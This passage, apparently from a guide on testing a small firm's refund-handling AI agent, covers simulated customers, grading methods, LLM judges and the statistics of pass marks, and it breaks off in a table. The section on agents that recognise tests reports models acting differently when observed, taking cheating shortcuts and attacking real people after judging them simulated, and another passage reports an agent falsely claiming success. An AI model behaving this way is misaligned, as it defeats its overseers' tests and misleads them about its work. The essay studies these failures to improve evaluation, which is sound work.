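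### One simulator and its default personas

The six-person firm will probably use the simulator and personas that come with its platform. Suppose the refund agent passes 92 of its 100 conversations, two more than it needs. If the choice of simulator affected the score as much as it did for GPT-4o, another simulator could have given the agent a failing score of 83. The difference may well be smaller for an agent that rarely fails. The firm can't just subtract ten points to be safe, because the error depends on the task and can raise or lower the score.

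Running the suite again with a different developer's model as the simulated customer costs little, and the conversations where the two runs give different results are the ones to read first. Matching results should reassure the firm less, because Zhou and colleagues found similar broad gaps in all 31 models, so two simulators can easily be too helpful in the same way.

The integrator should probably also put the difficulty into the facts of the scenario rather than the customer's mood. A simulated customer can't volunteer an order number that its instruction doesn't contain. The integrator can write a customer who has bought two similar kettles, has forgotten which email address they used and believes the returns period is 60 days. An instruction to be "frustrated" leaves the model to decide much more of the customer's behaviour, and the persona trial shows how that can go wrong.

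Personas that stand for nationalities need particular caution, because a test suite with a "customer from Kenya" may look inclusive but provide very little information about Kenyan customers. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customer a local name and city, the match with Indian participants improved by 7.9 points, the match with Kenyan participants worsened by 8.6 points, and the match with Nigerian participants hardly changed. Asking the simulator to be less polite moved the results closer to those of African American Vernacular English speakers but further from those of Standard American English speakers.

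### A check against a few dozen real conversations

Zhou and colleagues advise researchers who build benchmarks to use simulators for broad comparisons and have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. A small firm could use the same method. For example, the integrator could ask 40 people who didn't build the agent to try returning something from the test shop. It could also compare the simulated customers' messages with 40 of the shop's old chats, though customers may write differently to a person than to a machine.

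Forty conversations are enough to find faults in how the simulator behaves. If real customers often send three-word messages or paste in the wrong order number, and the simulated ones never do, someone comparing the two sets will notice within an hour. The firm can then rewrite the scenarios. It should check the new version against conversations it didn't use for the rewrite, since a simulator fitted to 40 particular customers may resemble only them.

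The same 40 conversations give a poor estimate of the agent's success rate. If the agent handles 32 of them correctly, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. That range is too wide to confirm or rule out a gap the size of the one Zhou and colleagues found. The sample also includes few customers from small groups. If one customer in ten writes in a second language, the sample will have about four of them, and if one in a hundred attempts fraud, there is about a two-in-three chance that it will have none.

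The check can make the simulated customers less unrealistic and may expose a serious fault in the agent, but it can't confirm the 92% figure. For customers the sample is likely to miss, the firm has to seek out people who write as those customers do, or keep a staff member in the conversation until it has seen enough of them.

### When the agent recognises a test

Another problem arises if the model inside the agent behaves differently in a test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) reports that models often remark that they are in a test and speculate about its purpose. Choosing a Chinese model no longer avoids this problem. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.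 Reading the reasoning text that a model produces before acting may reveal such remarks, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

The effect on behaviour is less clear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task built to tempt it into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. peralice calls these results, from a couple of days' work, very tentative. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models they studied doing worse in safety tests than in comparable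 real use. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for changed the results a great deal, whether or not the stated purpose was true.

None of this work involved customers asking for refunds, so the integrator can't use it to judge whether its 92% is too high or too low. An agent might check identities in a test but skip the check with real customers on a busy day, or it might refuse a valid refund in the test because the request looks like a trap. After launch, an agent might also mistake real customers for simulated ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a security incident in which a model attacked real people outside its test. It reports that in re-creations of the test, the model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated.

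The integrator can at least remove obvious clues that the agent is being tested, such as customer email addresses that all end in "example.com" or a tool named "test_refund". If Hsu and Arnesen's finding carries over to customer service, it is even more important to hide what a scenario is testing. For example, a customer who asks for a refund on day 31 of a 30-day returns period should also ask an ordinary question about delivery.

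## How the conversations are graded

Each simulated conversation leaves a transcript and a test database that the agent may have changed. To decide whether the agent passed, the integrator can compare the database with the correct final state, give the transcript to an LLM judge with a rubric (written questions that the judge answers about each conversation), or ask a person to read it. Each method misses different mistakes, so the refund agent's 92 passes mean little unless the reader knows how the firm graded them.

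### Comparing the database with the right answer

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) relies on database comparison because it gives the same result every time and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It can also catch mistakes that no reader of the conversation would notice. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, describes an agent that had to turn off an automatic reply but stored text where the software expected "true" or "false". The software treats any text as "true", so the reply stayed on. The agent reported success and quoted the stored value as proof.

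The comparison covers only the ending, so it misses a skipped identity check. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) ran an automatic checker over 58 conversations with perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The checker found that the agent had broken at least one procedure in 48 of them (83%), for example by not using a required tool. Some of these slips may have been harmless. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an airline test built on τ²-bench, an LLM judge records whether the agent followed the policy, but the result does not count toward the score.

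The grading also leaves out customers' opinions. Zhou and colleagues found that whether a conversation passed τ-bench was largely unrelated to how the people playing the customers rated it.

### The agent that did nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues audited ten popular agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). Seven had flaws in how they recognised success, seven had flaws in their tasks, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

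τ-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right ending is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns nothing passes. Such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. On the airline tasks it beat a real agent built on GPT-4o, which managed 35%. Another fake agent, which simply output all the data, passed 40% and 9.6%, because some tasks also required the reply to contain a certain piece of text. Both fakes would get the same score however often anyone repeated the test, so they would look perfectly consistent as well.

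Wrong answer keys cause the opposite error, failing agents that did well. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) reviewed every τ-bench task. One retail answer required exchanging an item for itself, which the shop's policy forbids. One airline answer required giving a customer $150 for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after a change or cancellation. Such errors capped scores at roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. The customer's instructions were also too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. With the answers and instructions corrected and the agent unchanged, GPT-5's airline score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%.

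Sierra, where Yao and colleagues built the benchmark, later adopted many of these corrections in τ³-bench, along with others from Anthropic and outside contributors. Researchers instead dropped the faulty airline tasks from Princeton's *Benchmark* page and kept 26 of the 50.

However, a silent agent can still pass after the answers are corrected. The corrected outcome for the delayed flight is to pay nothing, which an agent that does nothing also achieves. τ²-bench requires the agent to tell the customer certain facts, but this helps only in tasks that list them.

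The integrator can look for the same fault in its own suite. If 30 of the 100 refund conversations should end in a refusal, a silent agent will score 30%. Running a silent agent costs almost nothing, and each scenario it passes needs another check, such as whether the agent looked up the order and gave the customer the right reason. The scoring code needs checking too. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring function resets the database to work out the right answer and never restores it, so any program that reads the database afterwards gets the wrong final state.

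### What an LLM judge sees and what it is asked

An LLM judge can assess things no database records, but its blind spots depend heavily on what the firm shows it.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the fault-free originals just as often because the text it saw was identical. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every run with those faults and none of the 100 clean ones. Real faults are less clear-cut than planted ones, so an integrator shouldn't expect a perfect result, but showing the judge the tool calls is an easy improvement.

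The rubric matters as much. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, built by their own firm, Lumivate. Its judge scored whether the agent understood the request, kept to the brand's tone and personalised the conversation. Reviewers found 30 recurring problems, and half of them, such as losing track of the shopping cart or mishandling a confirmation, fell outside the rubric. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about carts or confirmations, and 113 of those conversations lost their mark under "brand voice". The release gate didn't use the judge's scores, so none of the notes stopped a release. This is one firm's review of one agent, so the exact rates won't apply elsewhere. A firm can fix such a rubric with little effort by adding a separate yes-or-no question for every mistake that would cost money or harm a customer.

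Code is better suited than an LLM judge to checking sums. In one case from Zhu and colleagues' audit, an LLM judge accepted a reply in which the agent gave two travel times that added up to 53 minutes, although the right answer was 63.

### People disagree too

A person can spot a problem that nobody thought to put in a rubric. But people are slow, get tired, and often disagree. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students watched recordings of agents using phones. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded.

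Raw agreement can flatter a grader, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When two people labelled agents' errors for *AlphaDiana* (2026), they agreed on 86.8% of the labels, but kappa was only 0.47, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement. A language model agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other (88.0%, kappa 0.54). In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), GPT-5 and a person judged whether agents had falsely claimed success. They agreed less often (83.5%), but kappa was higher (0.71) because the sample was balanced, which made chance agreement less likely.

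A judge's rate of agreement with people is most misleading when most conversations are good. In one check in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a person passed 90 of 100 conversations, and the judge agreed with that person on 77. A judge that passed every conversation would have agreed on 90. For a refund agent that usually succeeds, a judge could therefore agree with people 90% of the time without catching any failures.

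Human labels also depend on the instructions graders receive. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) treats the labels as part of the measuring instrument, because poor guidelines can create errors and some disagreements are real differences of opinion. If two of the shop's staff disagree about how to grade an agent that asked for the order number three times, the shop needs to settle on an answer and write it into the rubric.

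### One model family in every role

A firm with an account at one developer may well use that developer's models as the agent, the simulated customer and the judge. This is self-grading in the narrow sense, and the judge may give higher scores to work that resembles its own.

In experiments, some AI judges favoured their own answers or those of related models, by very different amounts. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. The difference ranged from −38% to +90% on a public set of questions and from −21% to +56% on the paper's own set. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, and that GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their family. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and the small Llama 3 8B underrated itself. In *Generating Constructive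 Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Qwen judge was also 2.78 percentage points harsher on its own family than the other judges were. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), by contrast, every model tested favoured itself to some degree.

Some of the apparent favouritism may be good judgement, since a strong model's answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies that separate the two by using tasks with checkable answers. It also cites evidence that same-family preference persists even when judges follow a rubric.

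Most of this evidence concerns the quality of written answers. The bias may be smaller for questions such as "Did the agent check the customer's identity before paying?", which leave less room for taste. None of these experiments used one model family for the agent, the simulated customer and the judge. In that case, a shared misunderstanding might be a bigger danger than favouritism. If the agent counts the 30-day returns period from the order date instead of the delivery date, a related judge may make the same mistake, and the simulated customer may be too helpful to expose it.

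As with the simulated customer, the firm can cheaply check the judge against a model from a second family. But it should choose its main judge by how well the model grades conversations that people have labelled, because a weak judge from another family could easily be worse than a strong one from the agent's own.

### Correcting the score for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of good conversations that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad ones that it fails. The pass rate it reports mixes correct passes with mistaken ones:

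observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for LLM judges:

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the refund agent's judge passes 98% of good conversations and 40% of bad ones. Its specificity is then 60%. If it reports a pass rate of 90%, the true rate is (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.50 ÷ 0.58, or about 86%. In 1,000 conversations, the numbers would look like this:

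| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good conversations | 845 | 17 | 862 |
| Bad conversations | 55 | 83 | 138 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The agent's true pass rate is about four points below the 90% mark it seems to reach. Even 92 reported passes out of 100 would correspond to a true rate just under 90%. The judge also understates improvement. If a better prompt raised the true rate from 80% to 90%, the reported rate would rise only from about 86% to 92%.

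With these figures, the judge's rate is too high when the true rate is below about 95% and too low when it is above that.

The formula is unreliable when the judge is poor. If the judge passes bad conversations nearly as often as good ones, the denominator is close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable. If the refund judge passed all 100 conversations, the formula would give a true rate of 103%. Zhang, Wang and Lei point out that no correction can recover the defect rate from a gate that never reports a defect.

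### How many conversations people need to label

About 200 labelled conversations is a reasonable target if half of them are bad. The 100 good ones would estimate the 98% to within about three percentage points, and the 100 bad ones would estimate the 60% to within about ten. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected pass rate would then be uncertain by about eleven points either way if the judge has graded 100 test conversations, about six if it has graded 1,000, and about five if it has graded a very large number.

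Bad conversations are hard to collect. If 14% of conversations are bad, a random 100 will contain about 14. With so few, the judge's specificity could be anywhere from about 35% to 85%. The firm would have to read more than 700 conversations to find 100 bad ones. It can take some from earlier, broken versions of the agent or plant faults as Mohammadi did, but if those faults are unusually obvious, the judge will look more accurate than it is.

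People could estimate the true pass rate to within about five percentage points without the judge by grading 200 randomly chosen test conversations themselves. For a single release decision, a judge this weak doesn't reduce the number of conversations they have to read.

Using a judge alongside human labels becomes worthwhile when the firm can reuse those labels for later versions of the agent. Reuse works only if the judge makes the same mistakes on the new version as on the old one, which *Bias and Uncertainty* states as an assumption. A new prompt may not change much, but a new underlying model can fail in ways the judge has never graded, so the firm should have people label a fresh sample after changing the model.

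### When an LLM judge is worth using

The obvious reason to use LLM judges is to save staff time. At five minutes a conversation, a person would need about 83 hours to grade 1,000 of them, and the firm might want to repeat the exercise after every prompt change. A judge can grade every conversation, including those in languages nobody at the firm speaks, and it doesn't become more lenient through fatigue. But it can also repeat the same mistake in all 1,000 conversations.

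Some judges are much better than the one in the refund example. The judge that *MM-ToolSandBox* uses for its agents passed only two of 56 conversations that a majority of human graders had failed, a specificity of about 96%. If the refund judge had the same specificity and still passed 98% of good conversations, a reported pass rate of 90% would mean a true rate of nearly 92%, and the agent would clear its pass mark.

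Using a model as a judge is easier to justify when the question is narrow. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to rate whole conversations, its overall scores were higher than people's by 18% of the rating scale. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses a more cautious design for business tasks. Code checks the final database, and in 30 cases a yes-or-no rubric covers something the database doesn't record, such as whether the agent revealed a hotel's confidential classification. A case passes only if it passes every check. Lu and colleagues also combined several kinds of grader in most of the fields they tested.

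A coding agent can now write a first draft of the database check for each scenario, which helps a six-person firm that may not have time to write them all itself. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, built a system for this and tested it on 58 τ²-bench tasks. Its checks agreed with the official verdicts at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.16 to 0.73 for checks written by ordinary coding agents using the same model. When the ordinary agents did produce a working check, it erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. For a release gate, that is the less harmful mistake, because someone at the firm wastes time reading a good conversation but no customer is affected.

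## How much a pass mark proves

Suppose the refund agent reaches its pass mark by passing exactly 90 of its 100 simulated conversations, and the grader has made no mistakes. The shop still can't be sure the agent will do as well with the next 1,000 customers, because a different set of 100 conversations could easily have produced a score of 86 or 93.

### What 90 passes in 100 can show

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. A common method for pass rates is the Wilson interval. With an observed rate p, n tests and z = 1.96,

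centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 90 passes in 100, the range for the agent's true pass rate is centred on 88.5% and extends 6.0 points either way, from about 83% to 94%. In a month with 1,000 conversations, the agent could mishandle about 55 to 175 of them.

An agent that passes all 60 tests could still have a true failure rate of nearly 5%, because an agent that fails 4.9% of the time will pass 60 tests in a row about one time in twenty (0.951^60 ≈ 0.05). At 1,000 conversations a month, that would mean up to about 49 bad ones. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of tests gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate, so a firm needs about 300 tests without a failure to rule out a rate above 1%.

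Relying on a pass mark alone can also lead a firm to release an agent that falls short or reject one that is good enough. If the mark is 90 passes in 100 trials, an agent whose true pass rate is 85% will reach it about 10% of the time, and an agent whose true rate is exactly 90% will miss it about 42% of the time.

All these figures account only for chance variation in which conversations were sampled. They assume that the 100 conversations are representative of those real customers will have, and no formula can correct for simulated customers who are too polite.

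### Reruns, tuning and a held-back set

A team that misses the mark may run the suite again. If every conversation has an 85% chance of success, each run has about a 10% chance of reaching the mark, but the chance that at least one of five runs reaches it is about 41% (1 − 0.90^5). Watching the results come in and stopping when the score looks good also raises the chance of passing.

Reruns do no harm if the team counts all of them. Five runs that total 425 out of 500 are better evidence than one run, and they give an estimated pass rate of 85%. Reruns also can't help an agent that fails the same 15 scenarios every time, since it will score 85 on every run.

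Tuning the agent on the suite is worse because it can remove those 15 failures without fixing the underlying problems. Suppose the builder reads the failed conversations and adds a line to the prompt for each, until all 100 pass. If five of the new lines help with similar problems elsewhere and ten only fit the wording of the test, the true rate has risen from 85% to about 90%, while the suite shows 100%. Averaging more runs won't reveal the difference, because the agent now passes these scenarios. Some of the new lines may also have caused errors that the suite doesn't cover.

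A held-back test set is the usual remedy. The firm writes, say, 50 new scenarios, keeps them from the builder and runs them once, just before release. If the tuned agent passes 40, the 95% range for its pass rate is about 67% to 89%, which is below the pass mark despite the perfect score on the development suite. Once the builder has fixed those failures, the 50 scenarios become part of the development suite, and the next release needs new ones.

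How much a pass mark proves also depends on how the firm splits its scenarios between tuning and testing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes a Google benchmark with 136 families of four closely related questions. Of these, 28 families are public and 108 are private, so no private question has a near-copy in the public set. An integrator that writes four personas for each returns problem should likewise hold back whole problems. If it holds back one persona from each problem instead, the builder will already have tuned the agent on every problem in the held-back set.

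### The same task several times

A single pass rate doesn't show whether the agent fails on the same scenarios each time or on different ones. For this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts, averaged over the tasks. If the firm runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

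where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 8, there are 45 possible groups, nine of which contain no failure, so the estimate is 20%.

Raising the pass rate to the power k instead would give 0.9^8, or 43%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this shortcut gives too high a result on average when the rate comes from a limited number of runs. If the true pass rate on a task is 90%, the correct value of pass^8 is 43%. Over many repetitions of a ten-run test, the formula with C averages exactly that value, while the shortcut averages about 55%. An estimate from one task and ten runs is still very rough, so the formula is most useful when the firm averages it over many tasks.

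The 43% also depends on an assumption about the suite as a whole. It holds if attempts are independent and every scenario has the same 90% chance of success. Real scenarios differ in difficulty, and three agents with the same average can have very different results:

| How the agent reaches an average of 90% | pass^8 |
|---|---|
| It succeeds 90% of the time on each of the 100 scenarios | 43% |
| It always succeeds on 80 scenarios and half the time on the other 20 | 80% |
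| It always succeeds on 90 scenarios and never on the other 10 | 90% |

Published results also differ from the first row. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of single attempts and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%, so a buyer comparing averages would think them equal. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded all 20 times on 46.9% of the tasks and Kimi-K3 on only 17.6%. If every task had been equally hard for them, both figures would have been about 0.002%. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) cites a similar pattern from another benchmark, Toolathlon, where only 22.5% of model and task combinations had both successes and failures across runs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested the assumption of independence and found systematic violations.

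Besides difficulty, repeated runs share the prompt template and the state of the cache, where a system keeps earlier results for reuse (*Measuring the Unmeasurable*, 2026). Ten runs on one afternoon may therefore agree with each other more than ten runs spread over a month would.

Repeatable failures are usually easier for a shop to deal with than random ones. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that a firm can take targeted measures against failures on a fixed set of tasks, but not against failures that occur unpredictably. A shop whose refund agent always mishandles gifts can send gift returns to staff, but if the agent mishandles one return in ten at random, staff would have to check them all. The Princeton researchers run each task five times to tell the two kinds of failure apart. They also say that 90% accuracy may be enough for an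 agent that assists a person but too low for one that works alone.

### The gap in current models

Kelly and colleagues tested how consistently 18 recent models answer questions that most people find easy. Each model answered each of the 544 questions six times. From those answers, the researchers calculated the chance of a correct answer on one try, on four tries at the same question, and on all 16 tries at a family (four tries at each of its four variants). The last column below shows the chance of getting all 16 right if the tries were independent and each succeeded at the single-try rate.

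| Model | One try | Four tries, same question | All 16 tries in a family | If all 16 were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 1% |

Repeating a question hardly lowers the best models' scores, but asking variants of it lowers them a lot. Failures cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Failing one question was a weak sign that a model would fail its variants. In most of the question families where one of the top 12 models failed at all, it failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly on all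 six tries.

If the agent passes one late-return scenario ten times, an integrator should therefore be wary of concluding that it "can handle late returns". Ten late returns with different dates, products and wording would be a better test.

The size of the gap doesn't carry over to the refund agent. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the questions are harder for models than ordinary requests. More than half come with an image, and mistakes in reading images account for 73% of the wrong answers. The models also had no tools and only one turn, whereas a refund conversation has many steps where something can go wrong.

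Many models let customers choose how much the model reasons before answering, and less reasoning usually costs less. When GPT-6.2 Astra was set to low reasoning effort, its single-try accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 94.9%, but its chance of getting a whole family right fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. If a firm tests an agent at high effort and then lowers the setting to save money, its tests don't cover the agent it releases.

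### These questions and questions of this kind

Repeated runs, like extra personas for the same problem, mainly show how well the agent handles the scenarios already in the suite. They show much less about how it will handle new ones, but a firm may be tempted to count them as new evidence because they are easy to arrange.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, publication AI 800-3 of NIST, the US government's standards and measurement institute. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The observed score can be the same for both, but the uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy because the choice of questions was partly luck.

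Milletarì and Kundu give a formula for the larger uncertainty. With M scenarios and N runs of each,

variance of the average = (variance between scenarios + average variance within a scenario ÷ N) ÷ M

Adding scenarios shrinks the whole expression, whereas repeating the same scenarios shrinks only the second term inside the brackets. In the paper's simulated example, with 20 tasks run 20 times each, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, about a third of the true figure.

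In the middle row of the earlier table, the refund agent always succeeds on four fifths of scenarios and succeeds half the time on the rest. The variance between scenarios is then 0.04, and the average variance within a scenario is 0.05.

| How the firm runs its tests | Uncertainty about these scenarios | Uncertainty about scenarios of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios, once each | ±4 points | ±6 points |
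| 20 scenarios, five times each | ±4 points | ±10 points |
| 20 scenarios, 50 times each | ±1 point | ±9 points |

The test in the last row costs ten times as much as the others but provides less information about the shop's customers than the first. A firm that can afford 100 conversations should usually spend most of them on different scenarios and repeat only the few where a mistake would be expensive.

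To get more from the same data, Keller and colleagues also use a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. They applied it to 22 AI models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, an announcement summarising the work, the method gives narrower ranges than simple averages but requires more assumptions about the data. It can also separate variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are valid, but results varied more between questions on the tables and more between attempts on the arguments.

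A six-person firm with one agent and one suite probably has too little data to gain much from this method. But it can still easily distinguish between the two accuracies, which matters when it chooses between two models. NIST reports that some models may differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark but not on the wider population. An integrator could therefore switch to the model that does better on the integrator's own 20 scenarios and find no improvement with customers.

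Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test suite. If the suite contains no gift returns, the calculated range doesn't account for how the agent handles them, and repeating the same tests won't change that.

### A third verdict, and tests that stop early

A gate with only two outcomes forces a decision even when the evidence is too thin for one. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a technical report on an open-source testing tool, proposes three verdicts based on the Wilson interval:

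- Pass, if the whole range is at or above the pass mark.
- Fail, if the whole range is below it.
- Inconclusive, if the range includes rates on both sides of it.

With a pass mark of 85%, 90 passes in 100 tests are inconclusive, but 180 in 200, the same rate, are enough to pass. The refund agent has a pass mark of 90% and 100 tests. Under the rule, it passes with 96 or more and fails with 84 or fewer. Anything in between is inconclusive, as its 92 passes would be.

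This rule protects well against weak agents. An agent whose true rate is exactly 90% would pass only about 2% of the time. But the rule often delays good agents. One with a true rate of 95% would pass only 44% of the time, and most of its other results would be inconclusive.

In Bhardwaj's design, a pass leads to deployment, a fail blocks it, and an inconclusive result goes to a person for manual review. A pass is also reviewed this way if the tests covered too little of the agent's behaviour. The coverage score includes the share of the agent's tools that the tests used and the number of different paths the agent took. AgentAssay applies the rule to each scenario separately, and a suite passes only if every scenario does. This is expensive because each scenario needs many runs. Against a 90% mark, 30 passes in 30 runs are still inconclusive under the interval rule, and a scenario needs at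 least 35 runs to pass, even if none fail.

To save runs, AgentAssay can use a sequential test, which checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. The firm first chooses an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, say 90% and 80%, and how often it is willing to be wrong. The program then keeps a running total:

- Each success adds ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90), or about −0.12.
- Each failure adds ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10), or about +0.69.
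- At −2.25 the agent passes, and at +2.89 it fails.

These limits accept about a 5% chance of failing a 90% agent and a 10% chance of passing an 80% one. Twenty successes in a row are enough for a pass, and each failure adds about six to the number of successes required. By Bhardwaj's formulas, the test takes about 54 runs on average if the true rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half of what a fixed test with the same error rates would need. (The report's own worked example gives averages of 52 and 34, which don't follow from those formulas.)

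Sequential testing takes fewer runs but supports a weaker conclusion. An agent with a true rate of 85% would take about 80 runs on average and have a roughly even chance of passing. A pass is therefore good evidence that the true rate is above 80%, but it doesn't prove that the rate is 90%. The firm also has to set the limits before it starts. If it uses the method on a whole suite, it should run the scenarios in random order, because if the 20 easiest come first, the test could stop before reaching the harder ones.

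Bhardwaj's experiments covered five models and three kinds of agent work (online shopping, customer support and programming), with 7,605 runs that cost $227 in total. Sequential testing stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, which is 78% fewer. But the agents passed every run in that comparison, which is the easiest case for a test that stops early. The experiment doesn't show how many runs the test would need for an agent that fails occasionally, or how often it would catch a bad one.

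Two other figures need similar care. Bhardwaj reports that "behavioral fingerprints", which summarise things like tool use and output length, detected 86% of changes where pass rates detected none, but no agent had started to fail, so these changes in behaviour had left the results intact. The reported 100% saving comes from analysing recordings of earlier runs, and a new version of an agent has none until somebody runs it. Experiments with deliberately planted faults were still in preparation. The three verdicts use standard statistics and don't depend on these results, so a small firm can adopt them with a spreadsheet.

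### What 50 to 200 tests can establish

Most small firms will have between 50 and 200 different scenarios. The table assumes that each scenario is run once and that the scenarios are a fair sample of customers' problems.

| | 50 tests | 100 tests | 200 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% range if 90% of tests pass | 79–96% | 83–94% | 85–93% |
| Passes needed for a clear pass at a 90% mark | 50 | 96 | 189 |
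| Highest plausible failure rate after no failures | 5.8% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 conversation in 20 | 92% | 99% | over 99% |
| Chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 conversation in 100 | 39% | 63% | 87% |

Fifty tests are enough to expose an agent that is plainly not ready, and they will probably reveal any common fault at least once. They can't confirm a 90% pass rate unless all of them pass. Doubling the number of tests narrows the range of plausible pass rates by less than a third, so a firm that has run 200 may learn more by reading the failures closely than by running another 50.

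Small suites are better at comparing two versions of an agent, provided both versions face the same scenarios. Suppose the old prompt passes 82 of 100 scenarios and the new one passes 90. If each had been tested on a separate sample of scenarios, two equally good versions would show a gap that large about 10% of the time. But if both faced the same scenarios and their results differed on only 12, with the new prompt passing ten of those and the old one passing two, equally good versions would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time. Milletarì and Kundu's data show how much pairing can help. They used repeated runs of 104 hotel and travel booking tasks to compare a model before and after extra training. Each version's average had a standard error of more than three points, but the gap between them had a standard error of only 1.1 points.

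The firm can also concentrate its tests on one expensive mistake. After 60 ordinary test conversations without a failure, there could still be up to about 49 bad conversations a month. If all 60 tests are instead attempts to collect someone else's refund, each with a different story, and the agent refuses every one, the highest plausible failure rate is still 4.9%, but it applies only to such attempts. With about 20 real attempts a month, the agent would let through about one at most, as long as the test stories are as convincing as the real ones.

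## How scores become a decision to release, hold or limit

The refund agent passed 92 times out of 100, so its true pass rate could be above or below 90%. The two firms still need a rule for turning several imperfect scores into a decision to release, hold or limit it. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, by Alexandre Maiorano of the software firm Lumytics, documents such a rule in use and is unusually complete because it lists the result of every run.

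### A gate that ran 38 times

The Lumytics assistant answers questions about marketing data using eight specialised agents and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Each time a developer merged new code into the main version, a program tested the assistant on a bank of questions and calculated five measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Pass mark | Worst result in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
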